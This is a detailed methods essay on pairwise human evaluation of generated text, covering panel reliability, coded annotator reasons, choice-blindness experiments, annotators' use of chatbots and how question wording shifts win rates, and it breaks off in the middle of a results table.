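Averaging works when readers disagree because of errors, such as tiredness or a misread line. The errors cancel, leaving the judgment that all the readers would have made under better conditions. If readers are divided, no such shared judgment exists, and the average reflects how many people of each kind took part. In the plain and ornate example, kappa is only 0.04 with votes labelled by screen position, but the formula still gives a reliability of 0.81 for a panel of 101. A second panel of 101 would almost certainly favour plain prose too, but the 40% of readers who prefer ornate prose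 would still disagree with the result.

Broukhim and colleagues also found that two fairly reliable panels can reach different verdicts. Average reliability was 0.81 for the people who heard the replies and slightly lower for those who read them. The two panels favoured the same reply for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. Some of this disagreement is noise, since the reliability figures cover all 200 replies and the two replies to a prompt were often close. But the panels also seem to have judged differently. In their comments, listeners mentioned the user more often than readers did, and the level of detail less often.

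When readers are divided, the win rate depends on whom the researcher recruits, as it did with experts and general readers. Recruiting more annotators from the same source would only make the win rate for that source more precise. A researcher has to recruit other kinds of readers and report their choices separately to find out whether the result holds for them.

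## The view that written reasons make the comparison more informative

A large enough panel can establish which text readers prefer, but votes alone don't show why. Supporters of written justifications say that reasons show what readers noticed and expose slips and misunderstandings, and that having to write one discourages people from clicking without reading. These claims need different evidence. Someone has to read the reasons beside the texts to find out what readers noticed or misunderstood. But the requirement could make people more careful even if nobody read their reasons, so testing that effect means comparing annotators who give reasons with annotators who don't.

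### One vote, three reasons

One RankGen prefix comes from Rebecca Harding Davis's *Life in the Iron-Mills*. A hungry girl turns up at night while a woman named Deborah is eating potatoes, and explains that her father is in jail. All three annotators preferred RankGen's continuation, in which the girl asks for food, but they gave different reasons:

| Annotator | Reason, in short | Likely category |
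|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the other text, Deborah covers the floor with potatoes | Common sense |
| 2 | The girl is hungry, so she would ask for food | Continuity |
| 3 | In the other text, Deborah asks where the father is, though the girl has just told her | Contradiction of the prefix |

The win rate counts the three votes the same, but a developer trying to improve the losing system would learn more from the reasons, because forgetting what a character has just said is a different fault from not knowing how people cook potatoes.

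### Turning reasons into counts

Researchers code the written reasons, because quoting a few good ones can't summarise hundreds. They write a list of categories, based on earlier work or on a sample of the reasons, and one person assigns every reason to a category, ideally without knowing which system won. A second person independently codes a sample, and the team reports how often the two agree before counting the reasons in each category.

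The categories always leave room for judgment. A second coder could reasonably put the repeated question about the father under continuity instead of contradiction. Many reasons also contain several points. One RankGen annotator preferred a text because it kept to the prefix's style and continued its history, while the other text repeated itself. If each reason can have only one category, the coder must decide which point mattered most.

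Krishna and colleagues coded all 600 of RankGen's reasons by hand. Their nine categories are loosely based on SCARECROW, an existing scheme for marking errors in machine-written text. They published this breakdown of the reasons for preferring RankGen:

| Reason for preferring RankGen's text | Share |
|---|---|
| More relevant to the prefix's topic | 37.7% |
| Better continuity, flow or chronology | 31.6% |
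| Does not contradict the prefix | 6.8% |
| Closer to the prefix's style | 4.7% |
| **All reasons about the link to the prefix** | **81%** |
| Better common sense | 8.0% |
| Less repetitive | 4.7% |
| More grammatical | 3.1% |
| Fewer contradictions within the text | 1.7% |
| More coherent, or other | 1.7% |
| **All reasons about the continuation alone** | **19%** |

This fits RankGen's design, and word counts weakly support the result. With plain nucleus sampling, 19.5% of the words in a continuation also appeared in the prefix, compared with 21.7% when RankGen picked the best of 20 complete samples. Repetition hardly changed, which may be why few annotators mentioned it. But human continuations shared fewer words with their prefixes (17.4%) than continuations from either method, so shared words are a poor measure of relevance.

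### What the 81% leaves open

Krishna and colleagues do not report how often coders agreed. If a second coder had chosen the same category for 80% of the reasons, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.26) ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 0.73, which is respectable, because two people assigning categories at random in the proportions above would agree about 26% of the time. But the 81% depends only on whether a reason concerns the prefix at all. Chance agreement on that question is 69%, so 80% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.35. A paper that reports a combined figure like this should therefore also report agreement on the combined categories.

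A bigger gap is that the table covers only the reasons for choosing RankGen, about 420 of the 600, and omits the roughly 180 reasons for choosing nucleus sampling. If four-fifths of those were also about the prefix, RankGen would have won on relevance by about the same margin as on everything else. The 81% would then mainly reflect how people judge continuations from either system. Krishna and colleagues released all 600 reasons, so anyone can classify the rest and check.

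Like the screening test, the study's job posting and instructions steered annotators towards the prefix. The job posting described the task as choosing which fragment "continues the context better", and the first sample reason in the instructions was that a text was "more relevant to the context". But annotators weren't simply copying the examples, because they seldom used the sample reasons about repetition and self-contradiction.

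At most six people wrote the 600 reasons, a hundred each. If one of them habitually wrote that a text "flows well", that alone could noticeably raise the share for continuity.

### Serious errors behind an even split

In the human evaluation in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, annotators' preferences split 51% to 49%. Their comments leave little doubt that both systems wrote badly.

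In the GPT-2 text, the man born in 1584 stays in office until 1742, when he would have been 157 or 158. In a kNN-LM text about the shooting down of an aircraft, a guerrilla force called ZIPRA exchanges fire with itself and captures its own members. The annotator still chose that text because its confusion was easier to look past than the other text's problems.

A fault that both texts share cancels out in the vote, however bad it is, and only the comment records it. In a third example, both systems were continuing a description of a motorway junction, and both drifted into describing a battle, one on the Kalka River and the other in the Falkland Islands. The annotator would have ruled out the first text for this, but the second had done the same, "so that's a wash". The annotator then chose the text that gave more information about the roads.

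The team concludes that both models made catastrophic errors at similar rates, but it gives only two examples from each model and no counts. Measuring the rates would require checking all 90 continuations for errors, because annotators explaining a choice don't have to list everything wrong with both texts.

Written reasons can leave out a lot, as one of RankGen's pairs shows. The prefix ends with Lord Acton's appointment to a Cambridge professorship in 1895. In RankGen's continuation, his first year there includes the assassination of George V, who did not become king until 1910, and the downfall of William of Orange, who died in 1702. All three annotators chose this text because it followed Acton into his new post, and none mentioned the historical errors. They may have missed the errors, or noticed them and still judged the other text worse. Written reasons are therefore good evidence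 of the faults they mention, but weak evidence that a text has no others.

### What experts and general readers write about

Chakrabarty and Dhillon collected reasons from 28 expert writers and 131 general readers, who compared literary excerpts rather than continuations. They asked both groups for two to five sentences that referred to specific passages. Experts wrote 126 words on average, and general readers wrote 79.

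General readers mostly praised texts that were fluent, well organised or easy to follow. When they mentioned emotion, they tended to call a passage moving or powerful without saying why. Experts discussed the narrator's voice and perspective, characters' inner lives, imagery, symbolism and sentence rhythm. They quoted more often, and they objected to repetition, overwriting and a tone that seemed put on.

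Some of the reasons help explain why the two groups voted differently. In one pair, the second excerpt described a man coming out as gay by email, in prose full of internet slang. An expert preferred it because the slang made the character convincing. A general reader found it too conversational, had to reread it, and chose the plainer excerpt. Both readers noticed the voice but disagreed about whether it was worth the effort. Another general reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, though Wallace was known for long sentences.

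Written justifications can also show when annotators agree for the same reason. Two experts compared a pair of imitations of the French writer Annie Ernaux, in which a narrator and her father feel out of place in an expensive restaurant. Both experts complained that one version explained the class difference too much and singled out the other version's remark that the narrator had not known what yogurt was. Two people are unlikely to pick out the same short sentence by chance, so this is better evidence of a shared standard than matching votes alone.

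Chakrabarty and Dhillon present these patterns through examples. They give the average lengths but no counts by category, so it isn't clear how often experts discussed imagery or how often two of them picked the same line. The groups may also differ more in how well they can describe what they notice than in what they notice. The experts had all taught writing, which involves explaining why a passage works. A general reader who writes that a story "flows" may be responding to the same rhythm that an expert would analyse at length.

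The experts were also less different from general readers than their reasons suggest. Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of them, after revealing that AI had written some of the excerpts they preferred. One said they had been looking mainly for readability, the standard the study associates with general readers, and might have chosen the easier text over the more original one. The expert said this in hindsight, just after a surprise, but it suggests that a polished literary reason may not fully explain a preference.

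### Slips and misunderstandings

Checking reasons against the texts reveals mistakes. One RankGen prefix describes a windmill that a millwright built in 1819 for William Button, whose widow and son Richard inherited it in 1837. All three annotators chose the continuation that begins by saying Richard built the mill. One praised that opening for connecting with the prefix, although it contradicts it. Another admitted, "I really don't know, neither seem to fit", and then criticized the other continuation for saying that the mill was built for Button, which is true. The pair counts as a unanimous win for RankGen, but the reasons suggest that one annotator made a mistake, one was close to guessing, and one made a considered choice.

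Coding wouldn't catch this mistake, which would go under "better continuity", because the categories record what annotators believed about the texts. Coding can also hide near-guesses. One annotator, comparing two accounts of a naval campaign, found the choice very difficult without knowing the history and picked the text whose first date was closest to the last date in the prefix. A coder would probably file that under chronology, alongside more confident judgments. A separate question about how hard the choice was, like the one in the kNN-LM study, would distinguish near-guesses from confident judgments.

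A reason can also show that someone clicked the wrong button. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, paid crowd workers to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search and to paste in a supporting passage. One worker rated a page definitely not relevant to a search for dogs to adopt, but pasted a passage about dogs in need of a home. A second worker, who saw both the rating and the passage, reversed the rating. RankGen's instructions contain a similar slip, in a sample answer that chooses Text 2 and then explains why Text 1 is better.

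Other reasons reveal assumptions that the researcher never intended. One worker marked down an Australian dog-rescue site because the person searching was probably American, though nothing in the task indicated this. In a comparison of continuations, an annotator might assume that stories have to be realistic and reject any continuation with a ghost in it. A researcher who finds several such reasons in a pilot can reword the instructions before paying for the full study.

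In a pilot by McDonnell and colleagues, the crowd workers and one of the researchers largely agreed with each other, but not with the official verdicts that were supposed to be correct. The official assessors had left no explanations, so the team never found out why the verdicts differed, and switched to a different set of pages.

### Does having to give a reason make people more careful?

The main study by McDonnell and colleagues tests this directly, though on search results rather than continuations. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged 700 web pages in two versions of the task, with five judgments per page in each. In one version they gave only a verdict, and in the other they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support it. The team paid five cents in both versions, let anyone take part and used no test questions. It scored the verdicts against those of TREC, a long-running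 programme that evaluates search engines, and ignored the copied passages.

| Measure | Verdict only | Verdict and passage |
|---|---|---|
| Single worker's accuracy | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined | 86% | 92% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

The requirement improved every measure of quality, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. If single workers were right 65% of the time and agreed with a kappa of 0.61, a majority of five could be right on at most 78% of pages, but the paper reports 86%. For the version with passages, the same calculation gives a limit of 87%, and the paper reports 92%. The team gave more weight to reliable workers' votes, but it says that simple majorities produced similar results.

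It is also unclear why accuracy improved. Searching for a passage may have made people read the page properly. Alternatively, workers who wanted quick money may have avoided the version that required more effort, leaving a more careful group. Which explanation is right may not matter to a researcher who only wants better data, but it matters more in a study of taste, where losing the impatient readers could change the result.

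The two-second difference applies to workers who had completed at least 20 tasks. They were only 8% of the workers but did about half of the judging, and beginners took longer to get used to copying passages. McDonnell and colleagues also cite earlier research in which trusted annotators typically needed twice as long when they had to mark supporting text. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, by Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, also reports more reliable judgments in an analysis of over 10,000 relevance ratings, but it comes from the same team and studies the same task.

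The passages could also be used to filter judgments. When the researchers kept only the judgments whose passages closely resembled another worker's, combined accuracy rose from 92% to 96%. In a third version of the task, a second worker reviewed the first one's verdict and passage. First workers misjudged 22% of pages, and reviewers reduced this to 4% without introducing new errors. The reviewers agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.85), partly because they had all seen the same first answer.

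### From search results to stories

Some of this probably carries over to continuations. Annotators who must quote both texts have to open both, and software can instantly check whether a quotation is genuine. Faking a reason then takes nearly as much work as writing an honest one, which is supposed to discourage cheating.

A free-form reason is a weaker safeguard than a copied passage. McDonnell and colleagues chose copied passages partly because an earlier researcher who required open-ended comments had received a lot of unhelpful text that was hard to filter out. Someone who hasn't read either text can write "Text 1 flows better" in three seconds. An annotator can now also have a chatbot write a detailed reason with real quotations, so even that no longer proves that a person read the texts.

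Typing also takes longer than copying. The average expert reason in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study would take about three minutes to type at 40 words a minute. If reading and choosing also take three minutes, a researcher could collect twice as many judgments for the same money by not asking for reasons. A sensible compromise is to ask for reasons on a random fifth of the pairs, without telling annotators in advance which ones. That would provide reasons to code and give them some incentive to read everything, at much less cost.

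Filtering readers by whether they quote similar passages would be a mistake when taste is involved, because it would exclude those with unusual but genuine tastes. People judging whether a page is about dog adoption should find roughly the same evidence, but two people who prefer the same story may legitimately quote different sentences.

McDonnell and colleagues could also measure accuracy because search relevance has an official answer, which most pairs of continuations lack. A researcher could test the requirement on continuations by randomly assigning annotators to give reasons or not, and including some pairs in which one text contains a planted contradiction. If those who give reasons catch more contradictions, they are reading more closely. A change in the win rate on the ordinary pairs would be harder to interpret, because people who know they must defend a choice may pick the text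 that is easier to defend.

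## The view that written reasons cannot be trusted as explanations

An annotator can read both continuations closely, write an honest justification and still be wrong about why they chose one over the other. Psychologists have collected evidence of such mistakes for decades, and some conclude that people often construct a plausible reason after choosing. Having to give a reason can also change what people choose, and some annotators get a chatbot to write the reason for them.

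### Stockings and a passage from Updike

The best-known evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which describes a failed attempt to influence shoppers' opinions of clothes by changing how the clothes smelled. The researchers found an effect of position instead. In one supposed consumer survey, 52 passers-by said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

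Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by looking for a plausible cause, rather than by remembering how they made it. For example, the knit of a stocking is a more plausible cause for choosing it than its position on a table. On this theory, people explain their choices correctly when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, and incorrectly otherwise.

Another of their experiments is closer to judging continuations. They gave 152 students an excerpt from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown while washing her. Some students read the full excerpt. Others read versions missing a description of the baby's messy crib, a description of the baby, or both. The cuts made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the excerpt, with averages less than 0.1 apart on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of those who read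 about the crib said the description had increased the emotional impact.

Students who had not read the two descriptions predicted almost exactly the effects that the readers reported. The readers' accounts of their own reactions therefore contained little that an outsider couldn't have guessed. An annotator who writes that a vivid description made one story better may likewise be repeating a common belief about what makes stories good.

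People can also reverse cause and effect when they explain their judgments. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Students who saw the cold version disliked his accent, appearance and mannerisms, and said these had made them dislike him. But his accent and appearance were the same in both versions, so the dislike of him must have come first. Similarly, an annotator bored by a continuation's plot might start to find its grammar clumsy, then give the grammar as the reason for rating it lower.

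These experiments don't show how often people are wrong in general, because Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected mistakes. They acknowledge that some people may have correctly said that another factor mattered more, or may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The stockings were also identical, so there was no true difference in quality to report, whereas two continuations nearly always differ. The philosophical dispute continues, and *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who rely on the stocking experiment are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal.

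Nisbett and Wilson's own theory implies that reasons that mention glaring errors should be the most trustworthy. If a text describes a man still in office at age 157, the error is hard to miss and an obvious reason to reject the text. The theory casts more doubt on stated reasons when the real influence is something annotators would not think of, such as which text came first.

### Defending a face one did not choose

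The stocking experiment reveals an error in the group but not which shoppers made it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect errors by individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it.

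People noticed the substitution at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed, the figure is at most 26%. The team named this failure choice blindness. Some people praised a feature that only the substituted face had, which cannot have been why they chose the other one. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the substituted photograph was solemn.

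Raters who did not know which trials involved the trick found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as ordinary ones. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading, that people might invent their ordinary reasons too. The ratings support this only weakly, because the raters judged how the explanations sounded, not whether they were true. The explanations also averaged fewer than 40 characters, so true and invented ones had little room to differ.

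The effect extends beyond faces to tastes and smells. Hall and colleagues (2010) secretly switched samples that people had just tasted or smelled. Participants noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

### Swapped chatbot replies

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick with written text. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies, not continuations, shown side by side, and picked the better reply in each pair. For half of the pairs, a new page then showed one reply under a heading identifying it as their choice and asked them to justify choosing it. On four of these pages, the reply was the one they had rejected.

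This produced 200 swapped trials. Participants objected in 18 of them, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never objected at all. The written reasons fell into four categories:

| What the reason contained | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that this was not the chosen reply | 18 | 9% |
| Details from the reply the person had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details from the reply shown on the page | 42 | 21% |
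| Only vague praise | 71 | 35.5% |

In one trial, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose a reply explaining that people had associated Venus, which shines in the morning sky, with the Devil. The next page showed the other reply, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and sun. The participant praised this reply as specific and accurate, citing the detail about the moon and sun, which the chosen reply did not contain.

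Two language models separately judged whether each reason counted as a detection, and they agreed every time. A reason counted only if the person explicitly stated in it that the displayed reply was not the one they had selected, so a complaint about the reply's quality was not enough. Other language models sorted the reasons by content. A manual check followed, and then a second round moved 13 trials to a different category.

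Because the rule is so strict, 9% probably underestimates how often people noticed. Nine participants who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. Someone doing paid work online may assume the swap is a website error and carry on, especially when they have to enter a reason before they can continue.

Not all of the 91% who did not object invented explanations. Only 42 reasons, about a fifth, clearly drew on the substituted reply, while 69 matched the reply the person had actually chosen. Another 71 were vague enough to describe almost any reply. Wu did not sort the reasons from ordinary trials in the same way, so the swap may not have made people any vaguer than usual.

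### Weak preferences and a missing text

Many of the participants probably had no strong preference, and a person who finds two replies about equally good can defend either without much difficulty. The replies were 50 to 500 characters long (about 90 words at most) and came from a public dataset that recorded an earlier annotator's choice for each pair. Wu's participants agreed with those choices only 56.1% of the time, not far above chance.

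Wu did not ask people how strongly they preferred their choice. In a separate experiment, language models were told that they had picked the opposite reply. They accepted this more often when their real pick had gone against the human label, which Wu treats as a sign of a weak preference. This is only indirect evidence about people, but it fits the idea that choices based on weak preferences are the easiest to swap.

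The design also tested memory. While writing, participants could see only the reply they had supposedly chosen, with no label showing whether it had been on the left or the right. To object, they had to remember the wording of a short text they had just read, in a session of 20 similar pairs. RankGen's annotators, by contrast, quoted from both continuations in their reasons, so they could evidently look back at each.

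The experiment shows that people can write a fluent reason for a choice they did not make, but not that ordinary reasons are usually false. In an ordinary trial, the annotator is explaining a real choice, and the features that led to it are still on the screen.

Repeating the experiment with both texts visible would separate forgetting from a deeper lack of self-knowledge. The researcher would leave both continuations on the screen and highlight one as the annotator's choice, occasionally the one they had rejected. If most annotators objected to the switch, Wu's participants had probably just forgotten what they had read. If most still defended the rejected text, forgetting the wording could not explain it, although they might have forgotten which text they clicked.

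The researcher could then ask for the choice again. Annotators who stayed with the wrongly highlighted text either had no firm preference or had changed their minds while defending it. A second group would need to choose twice with no swap, to show how often people switch anyway. It would also help to include some pairs in which one continuation plainly contradicts the prefix. Nearly everyone should have a firm preference on those pairs, so choice blindness there would be much more worrying than between two similar continuations.

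### When asking for a reason changes the choice

Asking for a reason can distort the results even when the reason describes the choice accurately, if the annotator would have chosen differently without having to give one. The standard example is a strawberry jam experiment in *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), in which 49 students tasted and rated five jams. Before rating, half wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about how they had chosen their university subject.

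Students who analysed the jams in writing gave ratings that had a correlation of 0.11 with the rankings of trained tasters, which is almost no relationship. For students who wrote about something else, the correlation was 0.55. Wilson and Schooler found a similar effect when 243 students chose college courses. The usual explanation is that people write down whatever is easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and then give it too much weight. An annotator could make the same mistake by rewarding a story for a neat plot point because rhythm is harder to describe.

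The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* urges caution about the jam result. Most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining their reactions, so they may have confused the jams. In an early version, five students explained their reaction to each jam right after tasting it, and they agreed more closely with the experts, though five people are too few to be conclusive. The ratings also closely matched the written reasons, perhaps because students wanted to look consistent. In that case, the reasons accurately described the ratings, even though writing them had changed the ratings.

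In another experiment, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) had people choose a poster to keep. Those who thought about their reasons before choosing picked a different type of poster from the others and were less satisfied with it three weeks later. This result matters for studies of taste because it doesn't rely on experts to define the right answer. A continuation that wins because it is easy to defend might be less enjoyable to read.

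Later research suggests that the effect depends on the task. In *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, McMackin and Slovic (2000) found that explicit reasoning made judgments worse on an intuitive task but better on an analytic one. Comparing continuations involves both kinds of judgment. Checking whether a character could have taken a ferry is analytic, while deciding which paragraph has the better voice is more intuitive. Requiring reasons may therefore help annotators find contradictions and make them worse at judging style, though neither experiment tested this.

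Asking for reasons also may not push choices in the same direction in every study. In the first two experiments of *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, people who thought about their reasons gave more weight to moral rules, but they became more inclined to act in one experiment and less inclined in the other.

The students wrote about the jams before rating them, whereas annotators normally choose a continuation first and explain afterwards. This order gives annotators some protection, because writing a reason can't affect a choice they have already made and can't revise. The software should therefore lock each choice before asking for the reason. Giving reasons can still affect later choices, because someone working through 100 pairs soon learns to look for things to write about. Experts may be less vulnerable. Mind Hacks' *when giving reasons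 leads to worse decisions* (2013) reports research finding that giving reasons doesn't distort experts' feelings in the same way.

Measuring how writing reasons affects a win rate would take a large study. Suppose system A wins 60% of judgments when annotators don't write reasons and 65% when they do. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 1,470 independent judgments in each group, more than double the 600 in RankGen's whole evaluation. Studies of the usual size could easily miss a shift large enough to change their conclusions.

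### When a chatbot writes the reason

Researchers can no longer assume, as psychologists could in 1977, that people wrote their own answers. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that between 33% and 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk were using language models for a summarising task. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs while people answered a survey about drones and privacy. In the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk for apparent use of a language model in at least one written answer.

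Every participant had an approval rate above 98%, so screening by approval rate did not keep chatbot users out. The team could not be certain who had used a chatbot, and could not distinguish people who used one to tidy up their grammar from those who had it write the whole answer. The data are from July and August 2025, before browser agents that can fill in a survey by themselves became generally available.

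In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34% of participants from an online platform said they had used language models to help with written survey answers. That is the share of people who had ever done so, and the share of answers written with such help could be much lower. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers that they believed a machine had written. Nine of the 155 admitted to using generative AI to fill in parts of that survey.

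The damage done when an annotator uses a chatbot depends on what the annotator asked it to do. If the annotator chose a continuation unaided and asked the chatbot only to write up the choice, the vote is still a human judgment and the study loses only the reason. If the annotator pasted in both continuations and asked which was better, the study has counted a language model's output as a reader's judgment. The written justification can be identical in both cases. In a study with three annotators, one person working this way would supply a third of the votes and a third of the reasons.

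Machine-written reasons can also make annotators seem to agree more than they do. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* found that machine-written answers were more alike and more positive than answers people had written before ChatGPT. If several annotators use the same chatbot, they may all submit reasons praising coherence and pacing, and a researcher who codes those reasons would find a shared standard that none of them holds. RankGen's annotators wrote their reasons before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so this problem is unlikely to have affected them.

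Detecting chatbot use from the text alone is unreliable. The researchers who had seen suspicious answers most often mentioned an AI-like style and unusually fast work, and only five of the 44 had used detection software. Judging by style is particularly risky with expert annotators, because an English teacher, for example, may naturally write the polished, well-organised prose that looks suspicious. A keystroke record is better evidence because it shows whether a paragraph was pasted in whole or typed and corrected, though someone can still retype a chatbot's answer by hand.

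Attempts to prevent AI use have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign of AI use, compared with four people out of 50 in the basic version. A gap that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk led to lower-quality answers. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes an earlier study by Veselovsky's team, in which up to 24% of workers still used a language model after being asked not to. A polite request takes little effort and is worth making, but the choice of platform seems to matter far more.

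### Reasons that anyone can check

Some written reasons are useful even if they don't explain the annotator's choice. In an invented example, the prefix establishes that a ferry stopped running in October, but Marta then catches it in the continuation. An annotator who points this out may actually have rejected the continuation for its dull repetition. They may have looked for a fault only because they had to write something, or a chatbot may have found it. The contradiction is there either way, and anyone can confirm it by reading the two passages.

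When a written reason reports a contradiction, a repeated sentence, an impossible date or a sudden change of subject, someone can check it against the text. This check is necessary because both people and chatbots report errors that aren't there. A reason like "Text 1 flows better" is too vague to check this way. It is evidence only of how an evaluator describes a preference, and if a chatbot may have written it, it isn't even evidence of that.

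Quotations also make it easier to detect when an annotator clicked the wrong button. Software could flag cases like the Lucifer justification, where the annotator praised words that appear only in the text they voted against.

Checking that a written reason is accurate does not show that it caused the annotator's choice. If 40 annotators correctly point out a contradiction, the researcher knows that the text contains it and that people noticed it, but not how many votes the text lost because of it. The same limit applies to the coded reasons in the RankGen study and the literary-excerpt study, which record how annotators explained their choices.

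Finding the cause takes an experiment like the one with the Updike excerpt. The researcher would edit the continuation so that Marta crosses in a neighbour's boat and change nothing else. Different readers would then compare the original and edited versions with the same rival text. If the original won 20% of its comparisons and the edited version won 45%, the contradiction had lowered the win rate by 25 percentage points, whatever reasons readers gave. About 50 readers for each version would be enough to detect a difference that large. Written reasons are useful for choosing which edits to try, since they suggest what may have mattered to readers. Vague qualities such as voice are much harder to test this way, because a rewrite that changes the voice will probably change a good deal else.

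## How the wording and layout of the task change the result

Researchers can edit a continuation to see which features of a text win or lose votes. They can also keep the texts the same and change the task, by rewording the question, adding a tie button or moving a text to the other side of the screen. If the win rate changes, the original result depended partly on the task.

### Thirteen ways to ask which speaker is better

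The main study of wording is part of ACUTE-Eval, in which Li and colleagues had crowd workers compare dialogues rather than continuations. Before comparing chatbots, they tested 13 questions about four qualities, with about 20 workers answering each. Workers compared a dialogue between two people with one between a person and a weak chatbot that repeated itself. Li and colleagues picked one such pair by hand for casual chat and another for conversations about Wikipedia topics.

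The table gives the share of workers who chose the more popular answer, which cannot fall below 50%.

| Quality | Question, shortened | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | Who is more engaging? | 82.5% |
| Engaging | Who would you prefer for a long conversation? | 87.5% |
| Engaging | Who is more captivating? | 84.2% |
| Interesting | If one is interesting and one boring, who is more interesting? | 86.7% |
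| Interesting | Who is more interesting to talk to? | 81.5% |
| Interesting | Who is more boring to talk to? | 69.6% |
| Interesting | Who would you rather talk to for fun? | 70.8% |
| Human | Who sounds more human? | 76.9% |
| Human | If one is a person and one a bot, who is the person? | 71.4% |
| Human | Who sounds more like a real person? | 76.9% |
| Knowledgeable | Who is more knowledgeable? | 88.9% |
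| Knowledgeable | If one is knowledgeable and one ignorant, who is more knowledgeable? | 100% |
| Knowledgeable | Who is better informed? | 85.0% |

Li and colleagues used the wording with the highest agreement for each quality, and concluded that poor phrasing can lower agreement a lot. Twenty answers per question are too few to show that. The four questions about interest averaged 77% agreement. If all four had a true agreement of 77%, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 19 points between the highest and the lowest, and the actual gap was 17. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 17-point difference between two wordings, the team would have needed about 90 workers for each.

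The question that produces the most agreement may still be the wrong one to ask. Anyone who noticed that the chatbot was repeating itself could have answered all 13 questions without thinking about interest or knowledge. "Who repeats themselves less?" would probably have come close to 100% agreement. Testing questions on an easy pair favours those that people can answer from one obvious fault, and these may work less well when both texts are competent.

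The team's later results are better evidence that the wording of the question matters. Workers compared human speakers with a chatbot that looked up facts in Wikipedia. They chose the humans in 62% of comparisons when asked who was more engaging, but in only 47% when asked who was more knowledgeable. When the humans were compared with another chatbot that had access to the same facts, workers chose them 73% of the time for being more engaging and 56% for being more knowledgeable.

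ACUTE-Eval also used several safeguards that suit continuations. Each worker's first pair was a control like the ones above, and the team discarded the judgments of anyone who preferred the weak chatbot or never gave a reason. Each worker could judge at most as many pairs as there were match-ups between models, because results in early trials were hard to repeat when a few people did much of the work. No pair of dialogues appeared twice.

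The team also compared a model with itself on three of the qualities. The votes split almost evenly each time, so they showed no sign of a software fault or a habit of clicking on one side. This doesn't show that workers understood the question, because random clicking would also split the votes evenly.

### Better, more interesting or more human

In *MAUVE* (2021), Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked crowd workers three questions about each pair of continuations. The continuations came from human authors and from four sizes of GPT-2, each with two decoding methods. The workers made 90 comparisons for every pairing of these nine sources.

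The team summarised the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each source one score based on all its comparisons. The difference between two scores predicts a win rate:

> chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(A's score − B's score) ÷ 100))

On the question of which text a human probably wrote, human text scored 47.3 and the largest GPT-2 with nucleus sampling scored 15.7. The difference of 31.6 gives human text a win rate of 58%. The same calculation for the other questions gives:

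| Which continuation... | Human text against largest GPT-2 | Medium GPT-2 against small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| is more interesting or creative? | 51% | 47% |
| makes more sense? | 53% | 50% |
| is more likely to be by a human? | 58% | 53% |

Researchers who asked only about interest could have reported that GPT-2 had caught up with human authors. But the differences in results between questions are small enough that some may be due to chance, and the nine sources ranked in much the same order on all three questions, with rank correlations above 0.9. GPT-2's faults often made a text seem both machine-made and dull, and workers answered all three questions on one page, which tends to make the answers more alike. In *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) cite RankME's finding that ratings of different qualities are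 less correlated when people judge each quality separately.

With stronger models, different questions about the same pair can produce opposite results. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), 100 university students compared pairs of answers to questions from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. One answer in each pair came from a user of the site and the other from a recent AI model. The students said which answer looked more like a real user's and which they would prefer to like or endorse. The table gives the AI answers' share of majority votes.

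| How the AI wrote its answer | Judged more human | Preferred | Pairs with different winners on the two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 6.7% | 60.4% | 56.7% |
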